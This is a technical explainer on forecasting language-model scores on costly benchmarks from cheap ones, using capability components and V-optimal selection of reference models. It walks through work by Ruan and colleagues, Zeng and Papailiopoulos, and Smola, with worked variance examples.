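# Choosing a Few Models and Benchmarks for Low-Cost Forecasts of AI Capabilities

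## How scores on cheap benchmarks forecast scores on costly ones

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and outside researchers run benchmarks to find out what a language model can do, and some benchmarks cost much more to run than others. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, needs one short answer per question. In an agent benchmark, the model works through each task over many rounds of action, which takes far longer. The number of benchmarks run on each new model also keeps growing. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) counts 40 rows of language benchmarks in the release report for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and 43 in the one for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and notes that such evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days.

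Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so a forecaster can often skip running the costly benchmark. Instead, the forecaster runs the cheap benchmarks on the new model and estimates the missing score with a regression fitted on earlier models. "Forecast" here means an estimate of a score that nobody has measured yet, or that the forecaster has set aside as a test, so the model may already exist.

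GPT-4 gives a concrete case. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, forecast its overall score on AgentBench, a collection of agent tasks, from its scores on seven ordinary benchmarks. They arranged the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, the score matrix. Four of its rows, with three of the seven ordinary benchmarks, look like this (scores in per cent):

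| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | AgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 34B Instruct | 54.6 | 76.9 | 48.8 | known |
| WizardLM 30B | 58.9 | 83.3 | missing | known |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 63.5 | 85.9 | 31.7 | known |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 86.4 | 95.3 | 87.2 | to be forecast |

MMLU, HellaSwag (common-sense completion of short passages) and HumanEval (writing short programs) are predictor benchmarks, and AgentBench is the target benchmark. CodeLlama, WizardLM and Llama 2 are reference models. Their AgentBench scores are known, and the regression is fitted to them to estimate how predictor scores relate to AgentBench scores. GPT-4 is a held-out model, so its AgentBench score is left out of the fit and used only to check the forecast.

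Ruan and colleagues held out the top tenth of models on AgentBench (GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2) and fitted the regression on models that trailed them by more than 10%. The forecasts for both were close to the measured scores. HumanEval and MMLU had by far the largest weights, which makes sense for tasks that involve a lot of code. However, the test covered only two models, and when the team held out a fifth of the models, the forecasts were somewhat too low, although they still followed the trend.

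### The full fit, step by step

Earlier forecasts mostly started from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Within one model family, meaning models of different sizes built to the same recipe, performance improves fairly predictably as compute grows. But a family usually has only three to five members, too few for a reliable regression, and developers of closed models such as GPT-4 do not publish their compute. Pooling families does not help much, because some recipes produce much better models than others with the same compute.

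Ruan and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that every model has a few underlying capabilities that determine its scores on all benchmarks, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they convert compute into capability. If this is true, models from every family can go into one regression, even when their compute is unknown. The team checked part of the assumption directly and found that, within each family, the main capability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, and the line explained over 90% of the variation.

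Their main data set covers 77 base models, that is, models straight from pretraining and not yet tuned to follow instructions. The models belong to 21 families, among them Llama 2, Qwen, Falcon, Pythia and StarCoder. The eight benchmarks are:

- MMLU, for general knowledge
- ARC-C, HellaSwag and Winogrande, for common-sense reasoning
- GSM8K, for grade-school mathematics
- HumanEval, for programming
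- TruthfulQA, for truthfulness
- XWinograd, for multilingual ability

Most of the scores came from public leaderboards, and the team got the rest by running standard evaluation software. The full fit is the regression that uses all the available reference models and predictor benchmarks, and every version that uses fewer of them is compared against it.

The fit starts by filling in the matrix's empty cells, which made up less than 1% of the total. The procedure first puts the benchmark's average into each empty cell. It then finds the main pattern in the completed matrix, replaces the filled-in values with the ones that pattern implies, and repeats until the values settle.

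Principal component analysis then condenses many correlated columns into a few numbers per row. With two benchmarks, for example, a plot of models' MMLU scores against their HellaSwag scores shows a long, narrow cloud of points, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the other. The long axis of the cloud is the first principal component, and a model's position along it captures most of the information in both scores. The short axis, at a right angle to the long one, is the second component. It captures the small remaining difference, which is whether a model does better on MMLU than its general level would suggest.

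With eight benchmarks the cloud sits in eight dimensions, but the idea carries over. Write B₁ to B₈ for a model's scores after subtracting each benchmark's average. The first component is the weighted sum

S₁ = γ₁₁B₁ + γ₁₂B₂ + … + γ₁₈B₈

whose weights γ, with squares that add up to one, make S₁ vary as much as possible across the models. The second component does the same with weights at right angles to the first set, and so on. The share of variance of a component is the part of the total variation in the matrix that lies along its axis.

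Ruan and colleagues tried one to four components and kept three, which gave the most reliable forecasts across their tasks. Each model therefore has three capability scores, S₁, S₂ and S₃, in place of eight benchmark scores. S₁ is roughly a weighted average of all eight, and they interpret it as general capability. S₂ gives more weight to mathematics and code, and S₃ mostly emphasises programming.

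The last step links the capability scores to the target benchmark:

E = h · σ(β·S + α)

E is the model's error rate on the target, between 0 and 1. The term β·S stands for β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃, α is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The sigmoid keeps forecast accuracy between 0 and 100%, whereas a straight line would eventually leave that range. It also flattens at both ends, as real scores do when models are all guessing or have nearly mastered a test. The factor h, which the team restricted to between 0.8 and 1, caps the error rate. With h at 0.8, for example, forecast accuracy can't fall below 20%. In most of the team's fits, h was 1. Least squares finds the values of the five unknowns (three β, α and h) that bring the curve closest to the reference models' measured scores. Five unknowns are few enough to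 estimate from a few dozen models, which is a main reason to condense the benchmarks first.

Each capability score is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, so the whole fit collapses into one weight per predictor benchmark. Ruan and colleagues published these weights before newer models came out, and anyone can redo the arithmetic. Take GSM8K as the target, with the model prompted to write out its reasoning. (The team removed GSM8K from the predictors for this purpose, since a benchmark forecasts itself rather well.) Written for accuracy instead of error, the sum inside the sigmoid is

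5.03 MMLU + 2.04 ARC-C − 0.10 HellaSwag + 0.96 Winogrande + 1.75 TruthfulQA − 2.39 XWinograd + 2.58 HumanEval − 4.77

with every score between 0 and 1. For Llama 2 70B the sum is 0.42, and the sigmoid turns that into a forecast of 60%. Its small sibling Llama 2 7B gets −1.64, or 16%. Ten more points on MMLU would add 0.50 to either sum, but that would lift the large model by 11 points and the small one by 8, because the curve is steepest in the middle. The negative weight on XWinograd does not mean that multilingual ability harms arithmetic. Each weight describes a change in one score while all the others stay put, which hardly ever happens among benchmarks that move together, so single weights deserve little trust even where their sum forecasts well.

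Because it is easy to fit old data closely, the team tested the regression on models left out of the fitting. They fitted everything on the 47 weaker models, those with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, and held out the 30 stronger ones. Even for filling empty cells and computing the principal components, they used only those 47. The regression therefore had to extrapolate to models better than any it was fitted on, as it would when forecasting next year's model.

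Capability scores did better on this test than training compute did on nearly every task the team tried, including several arithmetic and language tasks on which earlier researchers had seen performance jump abruptly at some model size. After publishing the fitted formulas in May 2024, the team checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts were reasonably accurate, though slightly off for GSM8K without written-out reasoning. Even before that check, the extrapolated curve for a task on transcribing words into phonetic script did not match the measured trend. The team suspects that none of its predictor benchmarks covers the skill. It did not correct for contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's questions leak into a model's training data and raise the model's score.

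### Why a few scores can stand for many

These forecasts depend on the columns of the score matrix being largely redundant. In the matrix of Ruan and colleagues, the first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three account for about 97%. If eight benchmarks measured eight unrelated abilities, each of the eight components would account for about an eighth of the variance, and the scores could not be condensed into fewer components.

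Two data sets from 2026 cover more recent models and many more benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's BenchPress combines a matrix of public scores with a predictor for the missing scores. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) adds three more matrices assembled from public leaderboards.

| Source | Score matrix | Cells filled | Components | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 base models, 8 benchmarks | over 99% | 3 | about 97% |
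| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 models, 133 benchmarks | 23.3% | 2 | over 90%, in fully filled parts |
| Smola | 5,452 models, 57 MMLU subjects | 100% | 2 | 90% |
| Smola | 263 text-embedding models, 56 tasks | 77.3% | 6 | 90% |
| Smola | 118 models, 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards | 31.2% | 8 | 90% |

The number of components ranges from two to eight, in large part because the matrices cover different models and benchmarks. The 57 MMLU subjects come from one test with one question format, so a model good at college chemistry is, unsurprisingly, good at high-school chemistry too. The matrix that needs eight components pools 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards, which Smola joined by matching model names. It covers more kinds of ability and probably contains more noise. Text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a list of numbers for uses such as search, are a different kind of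 system and are tested on different tasks.

The range of models also matters. The matrix of Ruan and colleagues runs from Pythia 70M, which gets 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing among four options, to Llama 3 70B, which gets 79%. Differences in general strength that large will dominate any analysis. A matrix of only the ten best models of a given month would have a weaker first component, and those are often the models that people want to tell apart. The two analyses also differ in method. Smola rescaled every benchmark to the same spread before counting components, while Ruan and colleagues left the spreads as they were, so benchmarks on which models differ widely had more weight.

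The BenchPress figure calls for the most caution. Principal component analysis requires a complete table, and three quarters of this one is empty, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos computed the shares on small blocks without gaps. The block with the most models had 42 models and 4 benchmarks, and two components explained 97.6% of its variance. The block with the most benchmarks had 13 benchmarks but only 6 models, and two components explained 95.9%. Scores for six models can vary in at most five directions after the averages are subtracted, so two components would explain much of the variance in that block even if the scores had little structure.

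The same paper also reports a second, more convincing test. It hid known scores, filled the matrix back in using one, two, three or more numbers per model, and compared the results with the hidden scores. Two numbers per model gave the lowest error. The paper then repeated the test with the newest 17 models removed from the fitting data, to rule out that the method was just copying from near-identical sister models. Two numbers were still best on the scale the predictor uses, though one, two and three did about equally well on raw scores. The first number again tracks general capability. The second separates models that lean towards coding and long documents from those that lean towards web search and competition mathematics.

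Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite two earlier analyses with similar results. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors behind 27 tasks from HELM, a broad evaluation suite, and Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that a single factor explained 85% of the variance across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. The number of factors depends on the matrix of scores, but nobody in this literature has found close to one per benchmark.

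### How to tell a good forecast from a bad one

Researchers report the error of these forecasts in four ways, and the choice can change the verdict.

Ruan and colleagues use the mean squared error on held-out models, which is the squared gap between forecast and measured score, averaged over those models. If scores run from 0 to 1 and every forecast is off by 10 percentage points, the error is 0.01. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so one miss of 20 points counts as much as four misses of 10.

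Zeng and Papailiopoulos prefer the median absolute error in score points. Half of the forecasts miss by less than this figure and half by more. They chose it because it is easy to read and a few very large misses do not distort it. For the same reason, it does not show how large the errors above the median are. A median error of 4 points is compatible with one in five forecasts being off by 20.

R squared compares the forecasts with the laziest alternative, which is to guess the benchmark's average for every model. Smola computes it on held-out models as

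R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

where the average comes from the models used for fitting, and each benchmark is first rescaled to the same spread. A value of 1 means perfect forecasts and 0 means no better than guessing the average. Negative values are worse than that. R squared depends on how much the models differ. If forecasts typically miss by 5 points on a benchmark where scores typically lie 20 points from the average, R squared is 0.94. The same 5-point miss on a benchmark where they lie only 6 points from it gives 0.31. There is a further catch when the held-out models are newer and stronger than the fitting models: the old average is then a poor guess for all of them, and a forecast earns credit merely for noticing that scores have gone up.

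Sometimes the exact score matters less than which of two models is better. The usual measure is then the share of model pairs that the forecasts put in the right order, which would be 50% for random guessing. Near-ties lower this share because an error of half a point can flip their order, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report it for pairs with a minimum gap in score. In their data, it rises from 83.8% for all pairs to 92.1% for pairs at least five points apart.

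Median error and R squared can give very different impressions of how well scores in the BenchPress data can be predicted. The predictor of Zeng and Papailiopoulos recovers hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points, which seems usable. Smola took a smaller version of the matrix, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, and forecast the scores of held-out models from five chosen benchmarks. R squared was −0.085, slightly worse than guessing the average. The choice of measure cannot be the whole explanation, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos also left half of each model's known scores visible and used a different kind of predictor. Still, large misses have little effect on a median but a large effect on squared error, so either number alone gives a one-sided impression.

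The R squared that a selection should reach can be calculated from the correlations between benchmarks, without testing on held-out models. In the same experiment, this calculation gave 0.756 for those five BenchPress benchmarks, which was too high. The BenchPress matrix has too few models with scores in common to estimate the correlations precisely, and the selection had partly fit noise. On the MMLU subjects, with thousands of models and no missing scores, the calculated and measured values were almost identical (0.921 and 0.920). Detecting this kind of error requires testing on held-out models.

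A forecast fitted to a small set of models and benchmarks often agrees very closely with the full fit, but both can be wrong. Suppose the full fit forecasts 60% for some model, the reduced fit forecasts 61%, and the model then scores 45%. The two forecasts differ by only one point, but both are too high to be useful. Using less data adds some error, which good selection can keep small, but selection can't remove the error already in the full fit. That error may come from a skill that no predictor benchmark tests, as with the phonetic transcription task, or from a new model that departs from the old pattern. Agreement with the full fit shows only how much accuracy is lost by using less data, so held-out models are needed to check how accurate the forecasts are.

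A method for selecting benchmarks should be compared with random sets of the same size, averaged over many draws because a single set may do unusually well by chance. Since benchmarks are redundant, even an arbitrary small set may predict the others quite well. In Smola's experiments on MMLU, five subjects drawn at random predicted the rest with an R squared of 0.890, and the best selection rule reached 0.920. With a single subject the gap was wider, 0.751 against 0.860. On the BenchPress data, no rule was significantly better than random choice at any size. A report that five well-chosen benchmarks predict the others is therefore weak evidence for the method of choosing them.

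### Where the savings come from

To make forecasts, one must pay to run the target benchmark on every reference model before the first forecast, and then to run every predictor benchmark on each new model. With r reference models, p predictor benchmarks and n new models, that makes r runs of the target and n × p runs of the predictors, and the cost of each run is the total cost of its questions. This count assumes that the reference models' predictor scores are already public, as most were for Ruan and colleagues.

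Using fewer reference models reduces r, the number of runs on the target benchmark. This saving matters most to someone who has just written an expensive benchmark, for which no scores exist yet. With the 47 reference models of the full fit, they would need 47 costly runs before they could forecast anything. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 can be enough if they are chosen by V-optimality, a rule that favours the reference models that leave the least uncertainty in the regression's predictions. The drawback is that the coefficients β and α are estimated from fewer points.

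Using fewer predictor benchmarks reduces the number of runs needed for every new model. Testing 30 intermediate versions of a model during training takes 1,200 runs with 40 benchmarks, but only 150 with five. However, the capability scores can become less accurate, because a smaller set of benchmarks can miss a whole ability. If the five included no programming test, the AgentBench forecast would lose the predictor with the most weight.

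Using fewer questions makes a benchmark cheaper to run, whether its scores are being forecast or used to forecast others. Benchmarks vary widely in length. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, has 2,500, while the science test GPQA Diamond has 198. A shortened benchmark estimates the full score from some of the questions, which adds noise. For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) is about 1 percentage point with 2,500 questions and 5 points with 100 drawn at random.

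Using fewer reference models and fewer target questions together multiplies the savings. Running 12 reference models on a tenth of the target's questions takes under 3% of the questions that 47 full runs would. But the errors also combine, because a regression on 12 models can average out little of the noise in their scores, and shortening the target makes each score noisier.

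## Choosing reference models for low average prediction error

Someone with a new benchmark and a budget for 12 runs must choose the 12 models before any model has a score on it. V-optimality can be used at this stage because it requires only the candidates' capability scores, which are usually already available. The rule comes from optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing which measurements to take when each one costs money.

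### From noisy scores to a selection rule

The derivation uses a straight-line regression, which is simpler than the sigmoid of the full fit. Suppose that model i's score on the target benchmark is

yᵢ = sᵢb + eᵢ

Here sᵢ is a row containing a 1 followed by the model's capability scores, and b is the column of coefficients. The 1 multiplies the regression's constant. The noise eᵢ is whatever the capability scores do not explain, such as the effect of a training recipe that happens to suit this benchmark. We assume for now that the noise has the same variance σ² for every model and is unrelated across models.

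Stack the rows of all the candidates into a matrix S, and the rows of the models that the forecaster actually runs, the subset M, into a smaller matrix S_M. Least squares then estimates the coefficients as

b̂ = (S_M′S_M)⁻¹ S_M′y_M

where the prime swaps rows and columns and y_M holds the measured scores. Putting S_M b + e_M in place of y_M gives the error of the estimate:

b̂ − b = (S_M′S_M)⁻¹ S_M′e_M

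The variance of this error is σ²(S_M′S_M)⁻¹, a square table with the variance of each coefficient on its diagonal.

A forecaster cares about the coefficients only because of the forecasts they produce. The forecast for model i is sᵢb̂, and its variance is

σ² sᵢ(S_M′S_M)⁻¹sᵢ′

Adding this up over all the candidates gives σ² times

V(M) = Tr(S′S (S_M′S_M)⁻¹)

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Dividing by the number of candidates would turn the sum into an average. Neither that number nor σ² depends on the choice of M, so the subset with the lowest V(M) also has the lowest average prediction variance.

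The formula no longer contains the measured scores, so a forecaster can choose the models before running any of them and use the same selection for several target benchmarks. However, V(M) covers only the error that comes from estimating the coefficients on few models. It leaves out the new model's own noise and any error from giving the regression the wrong shape.

### Why spread matters

In this example, four candidates have one capability score each, at −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the budget covers two runs. The table gives each candidate's forecast variance, in units of σ², and the total.

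| Models run | At −3 | At −1 | At 1 | At 3 | V(M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all four | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2 |
| −3 and 3 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1 | 3.11 |
| −3 and 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.50 | 5 |
| −1 and 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| 1 and 3 | 13 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

A line fitted to two models passes through both of their scores, so the variance at those two models is σ² whichever pair is chosen. The pairs differ in the variance at the other models. With the fitted models at 1 and 3, the forecast for the model at −3 is three times the score at 1 minus twice the score at 3, and its variance is (9 + 4)σ² = 13σ². The two models are so close together that a little noise in either score tilts the line, and the resulting error grows with distance. With the fitted models at −3 and 3, the forecast for the model at −1 is two thirds of the score at −3 plus one third of the score at 3. Its variance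 is (4/9 + 1/9)σ² = 5σ²/9, which is less than that of a single measurement.

If the noise is typically 5 percentage points, the fitted line is off by about 3.5 points with all four models, 4.4 with the outer pair, 8.7 with the inner pair and 11.2 with the two strongest. Using the outer pair instead of all four models halves the cost and adds less than a point of error. Using the two strongest costs the same as using the outer pair, but the error is roughly triple that of all four models.

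With three capability scores, the chosen models need to be spread out along all three. If they differed only in general strength, the regression could not separate the effect of programming skill from that of general strength, and V(M) would be very large. Two models on the list below for 12 runs provide a useful contrast. In the data of Ruan and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, which was trained mainly on code, gets 48% on HumanEval and 53% on HellaSwag. Llama 2 7B, with almost the same training compute, gets 13% on HumanEval and 78% on HellaSwag.

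Rescaling a capability score does not change V(M), which depends on how widely the chosen models are spread along each component relative to all the candidates. The third component therefore matters as much as the first, even though the first accounts for nearly 80% of the variance in the scores. Equal weighting is sensible when nobody knows which components the target benchmark will depend on. If the target depends only on general capability, however, some of the runs go towards estimating coefficients that are close to zero.

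### Whole families in or out

Choosing any 12 of the 77 base models would mean comparing about 37 trillion sets. Ruan and colleagues narrowed the search by including or excluding each model family as a whole. They expected the resulting sets to be easier to interpret and more likely to be adopted by other researchers. The 21 families form only about two million combinations, so they could check every one that fitted the budget. They also required every set to include Llama 2 because it was the most representative and widely used family at the time.

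Neither restriction can lower V(M). In the example with four models, suppose the models at −3 and −1 form one family and those at 1 and 3 form another. A budget of two models then covers only one family, which gives a V of 20, while a mixed pair could give 3.11. The increase is smaller for real families because many cover a wide range. For example, Falcon 1B gets 25% on MMLU and Falcon 180B gets 70%.

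The search produced these lists:

| Family | 8 models | 12 models | 20 models | 8 models, none above 7B | 12 models, none above 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7, 13, 70 | 7, 13, 70 | 7, 13, 70 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama | – | – | – | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3 | – | 8, 70 | – | – | – |
| CodeLlama | – | – | 7, 13, 34, 70 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-Coder | – | 1.3, 6.7, 33 | 1.3, 6.7, 33 | 1.3, 6.7 | 1.3, 6.7 |
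| Falcon | – | 1, 7, 40, 180 | 1, 7, 40, 180 | – | 1, 7 |
| Gemma | – | – | – | – | 2, 7 |
| Mixtral | 8x7 | – | 8x7 | – | – |
| MPT | 7, 30 | – | 7, 30 | 7 | 7 |
| Phi | Phi-1.5, Phi-2 | – | – | Phi-1.5, Phi-2 | Phi-1.5, Phi-2 |
| Qwen | – | – | 7, 14, 72 | 7 | 7 |

Each column is one list. The numbers are model sizes in billions of parameters, except for Phi, where they are part of the models' names. The last two lists are for forecasters who can't run large models. The 12-model list includes strong models (Llama 3), weak ones (the smaller Falcons) and programming specialists (DeepSeek-Coder). The 8-model list omits DeepSeek-Coder but includes Phi, a family of small models trained on synthetic text. Phi-2 scores 49% on HumanEval, higher than Llama 2 70B, but only 53% on the multilingual XWinograd, where guessing scores about 50%.

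The first three lists do not build on one another. The 8-model and 12-model lists share only the three Llama 2 models, so moving from 8 to 12 models takes nine new runs instead of four. This happens because each family has a fixed number of models, and the search has to choose a new combination of families for each budget. A forecaster who has already run eight models would do better to keep them and search for the four additions that lower V(M) most. The two small-model lists do not have this problem, because the longer one contains the shorter.

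Anyone who repeats the search should also check that it accounts for the regression's constant, α. Ruan and colleagues define S as the matrix of capability scores, with one column for each of the three components but no column of 1s for the constant. Leaving that column out can change the ranking a good deal, because the calculation then treats the score of an average model as already known, and a set of strong models alone can look quite good. In the four-model example, V falls to 1.11 for the outer pair, 10 for the inner pair and 2 for the two strongest models, which were the worst choice when the constant had to be estimated. The published 12-model list contains weak and strong models, so the omission probably did little harm there, but adding the column takes almost no effort.

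### Twelve models against forty-seven

To test the rule, Ruan and colleagues forecast GSM8K scores under three ways of prompting. In plain prompting, the model sees a few solved examples and gives its answer directly. In chain of thought, it sees eight examples with written-out reasoning and does the same before answering. In self-consistency, it produces five chains of thought for each question, and the most common answer is taken as its final answer. They used the 47 weaker models from the full fit as candidates and held out the 30 stronger ones.

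The team concludes that 12 of the 47 models maintain the overall accuracy of the forecasts, and that with more than eight models the fitted curves have already converged. Its plots give a mean squared error for each fit. The square roots of these errors, in percentage points, show how large a typical miss is:

| Reference models | Plain prompting | Chain of thought | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
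| 4 by V-optimality | 3 | 18 | 20 |
| 8 by V-optimality | 3 | 16 | 16 |
| 12 by V-optimality | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| 20 by V-optimality | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| all 47 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 at random | 10 | 23 | 14 |
| 8 at random | 5 | 33 | 30 |
| 12 at random | 4 | 23 | 24 |
| 20 at random | 7 | 40 | 18 |

For plain prompting, eight well-chosen models do as well as all 47, but scores stay below about 40% in the plots, which leaves less room for large misses. With written-out reasoning, the typical miss is 11 points for 12 models and 7 for all 47. The team's overall measure, the geometric mean of the three squared errors, is about 0.0051 for 12 models and 0.0027 for all 47. Twelve models follow the trend well at about a quarter of the cost, but their squared error is roughly twice as large, so it is rather generous to say that they maintain the accuracy.

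The forecast for Llama 2 70B converges with 12 reference models but not with eight. Reading the chain-of-thought curves at that model's training compute gives about 34% with four reference models, 44% with eight, 61% with 12, 60% with 20 and 61% with all 47.

Four models are also too few because the fit has five unknowns, so the curve can pass exactly through all four. The chain-of-thought fit has almost no error on the four reference models but typically misses the held-out ones by 18 points. A close fit to so few models is therefore no evidence that the forecast will be accurate.

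Random selection did much worse in nearly every case. The curve from 20 random models (the largest random set, listed as 16 models in the accompanying text) would put Llama 2 70B close to 100%. But the plotted random fits use only one draw of models for each size, all from the same seed, so the results are predictably noisy. For example, 12 random models beat 20 on two of the three targets, and four random models beat the four chosen ones on self-consistency. Averages over many draws would show how large the advantage of the chosen models usually is. The comparison may also mix two effects, because V-optimality picked whole families while the random sets seem to have been drawn model by model. Random sets of whole families would be the natural control for this.

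The 12 models in this test cannot be the 12 on the published list. The 47 candidates for the test took at most as much training compute as Llama 2 7B, but the published list includes Llama 3 70B and Falcon 180B, which took far more. The published small-model list doesn't match either, because it includes Qwen 7B and Gemma 7B, which are also over the limit. The test therefore supports the selection method, but the accuracy of the published lists is still unmeasured.

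### When the assumptions fail

The most serious weakness is that V(M) assumes a straight line, whereas the forecast uses a sigmoid. A model scoring near 0% or 100% provides little information about how steeply the curve rises in between, because the sigmoid is so flat there that even large differences in capability barely change the score.

Multiplying each model's row by the slope of the curve at that model's score adapts the four-model example to a sigmoid. If the curve is gentle and the four models score 18%, 38%, 62% and 82%, V is 4.76 for the outer pair and 6.03 for the inner pair, so the outer pair is still slightly better. If the curve is three times as steep, the scores become 1%, 18%, 82% and 99%. V is then 211 for the outer pair and 2.05 for the inner pair, so the rule for straight lines would select nearly the worst pair.

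How much this matters depends on the target. For GSM8K with chain of thought, the published formula gives scores of about 8% for MPT 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, 45% for Qwen 7B and 69% for Phi-2. All four are on the small-model lists, so the lists cover the steep part of this curve. On a benchmark of long agent tasks, every model on the lists might score close to zero, and 12 runs would show little more than that the benchmark is too hard for small models. Ruan and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem in the full fit for a Persian question-answering task, where few reference models scored above chance and the forecasts became less certain.

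The remedy is to guess roughly how hard the target is and leave out models likely to score near the floor or the ceiling. This gives up part of the rule's main advantage, that it needs no information about the target. Forecasters can also choose in stages by running a few models, fitting a rough curve, and picking the next ones where the forecast is still uncertain. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) uses a similar staged method to choose training runs for scaling laws. The method consistently beat classical design rules and often came close to the accuracy of the full set of runs with about 10% of the training budget. This evidence is indirect, since training new models to fit a scaling law is a different problem from running existing ones on a benchmark, but it suggests that fixing the selection in advance loses some accuracy.

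Equal noise across models is a milder assumption. On a benchmark with 200 questions, chance alone gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points for a model that gets half of them right and 1.5 points for one that gets 5% right. Models also depart from the common pattern to different degrees, and longer benchmarks do not remove this difference. If forecasters have reason to think some scores are noisier than others, they can correct the formula by dividing each model's row in S_M by the size of that model's noise.

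The derivation also treats the capability scores as exact, but for half of the 12-model list they are partly guesses. The published table of scores has no HumanEval result for the four Falcon models and no ARC-C result for the two Llama 3 models. The procedure for missing cells filled these in from the main pattern across the other benchmarks, so it gave the Falcon models about the programming ability that their general strength would suggest. If their real ability differs, the regression places them at the wrong point on the programming axis, and V(M) does not account for this error.

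Errors are less likely to be independent when the list includes whole families, because members of a family share most of their training data and methods. If some of the target's questions leaked into that data, all the members will probably score too high, and running four of them instead of one will not average the error away. If errors within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the four Falcon models count as 1.6 independent models for estimating the general level of the curve, and the whole list of 12 counts as about six. However, a shared error cancels when one compares members of the same family, so the estimate of the curve's slope may be more precise than the formula implies. Different families are not always independent either. Meta built CodeLlama by training Llama 2 further on code, so seven of the models on the 20-model list have a common origin.

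Finally, the rule was tested on only three targets, all of which use GSM8K questions. Self-consistency repeats chain of thought five times, so the forecasts for those two targets tend to succeed or fail together. The full fit also covered agent benchmarks, several arithmetic and language tasks, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The selection code and the scores for many of these are public, so testing small sets of reference models on them would take only computing time and no new benchmark runs.

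## Choosing reference models when the target is stronger or costs differ

V-optimality averages the forecast variance over existing models and counts each model as one run, regardless of cost. But most forecasts concern a new model stronger than all of these, and running Falcon 180B costs far more than running Falcon 1B. Either fact can change which reference models are worth running.

### Forecasting a model beyond the range

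Suppose the four candidates again have capability scores of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the new model has a score of 5. The forecaster knows the 5 in advance, because it comes from the cheap predictor benchmarks. With a straight line and one capability score, the variance of a forecast at capability x is

σ²(1/n + (x − m)²/Q)

where n is the number of reference models, m is their average capability and Q is the sum of their squared distances from m. The first term comes from uncertainty about the height of the line. The second comes from uncertainty about its slope and grows with the square of the distance between m and the target.

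For the pair at −3 and 3, m is 0 and Q is 18, so the variance at 5 is 1/2 + 25/18 = 1.89 in units of σ². All four models together give 1.5, the pair at −1 and 1 gives 13, and the pair at 1 and 3 gives 5. The two strongest models were a worse choice than the inner pair when averaged over the existing models, but they are much better for forecasting the stronger model. Both pairs are equally narrow, but the centre of the strongest pair is only 3 units from the target, while the centre of the inner pair is 5 units away. The outer pair is still the best pair, so running only the strongest models remains a poor plan if the line is straight.

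If the noise is typically 5 percentage points, the fitted line at capability 5 is off by about 6.1 points with all four models, 6.9 with the outer pair, 11.2 with the strongest pair and 18.0 with the inner pair. The new model's own noise adds another σ² to the variance whichever models the forecaster runs, which raises the first two figures to 7.9 and 8.5. Running all four models instead of the outer pair would therefore reduce the forecast's typical error by only 0.6 points.

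The three pairs rank in the same order on the gentler of the two sigmoids used earlier, but the differences between them are smaller. The new model should score about 92% on this sigmoid, where the curve is already flattening. The variance is 0.42 for the outer pair, 0.97 for the strongest pair and 1.16 for the inner pair.

To aim the rule at new models in general, the forecaster can minimise

Tr(T′T (S_M′S_M)⁻¹)

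where T has one row for each model to be forecast. This is V(M) with those models in place of the candidates. It also helps when there are several capability scores. If the new model is far ahead in general capability but ordinary in programming, the formula gives more weight to spread in general capability, whereas V(M) treats the components equally. If the new model does not exist yet, T can contain a few guesses.

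### D-, A- and I-optimality

Optimal experimental design has other criteria, also named by letters. Write X for S_M′S_M, which statisticians call the information matrix of the chosen models.

- D-optimality maximises det(X), the determinant. The region of coefficient values that fit the data about equally well has a volume proportional to 1/√det(X), so the criterion answers how precisely the chosen models determine all the coefficients together.
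- A-optimality minimises Tr(X⁻¹), the sum of the coefficients' variances in units of σ². It answers how precisely they determine the average coefficient.
- I-optimality minimises ∫ s X⁻¹s′ w(s) ds, where w(s) gives the weight of each point s in some range of capability. It answers how accurate the forecasts are on average over that range.

V-optimality is I-optimality with a list of models in place of a continuous range, so the integral becomes a sum. If the list is long and covers the range evenly, the two criteria give nearly the same selection of models. The table applies the criteria to the example, with the range for I-optimality running evenly from −3 to 3.

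| Models run | D (higher is better) | A (lower is better) | I (lower is better) | Variance at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all four | 80 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| −3 and 3 | 36 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.89 |
| −1 and 3 | 16 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| −3 and 1 | 16 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| −1 and 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

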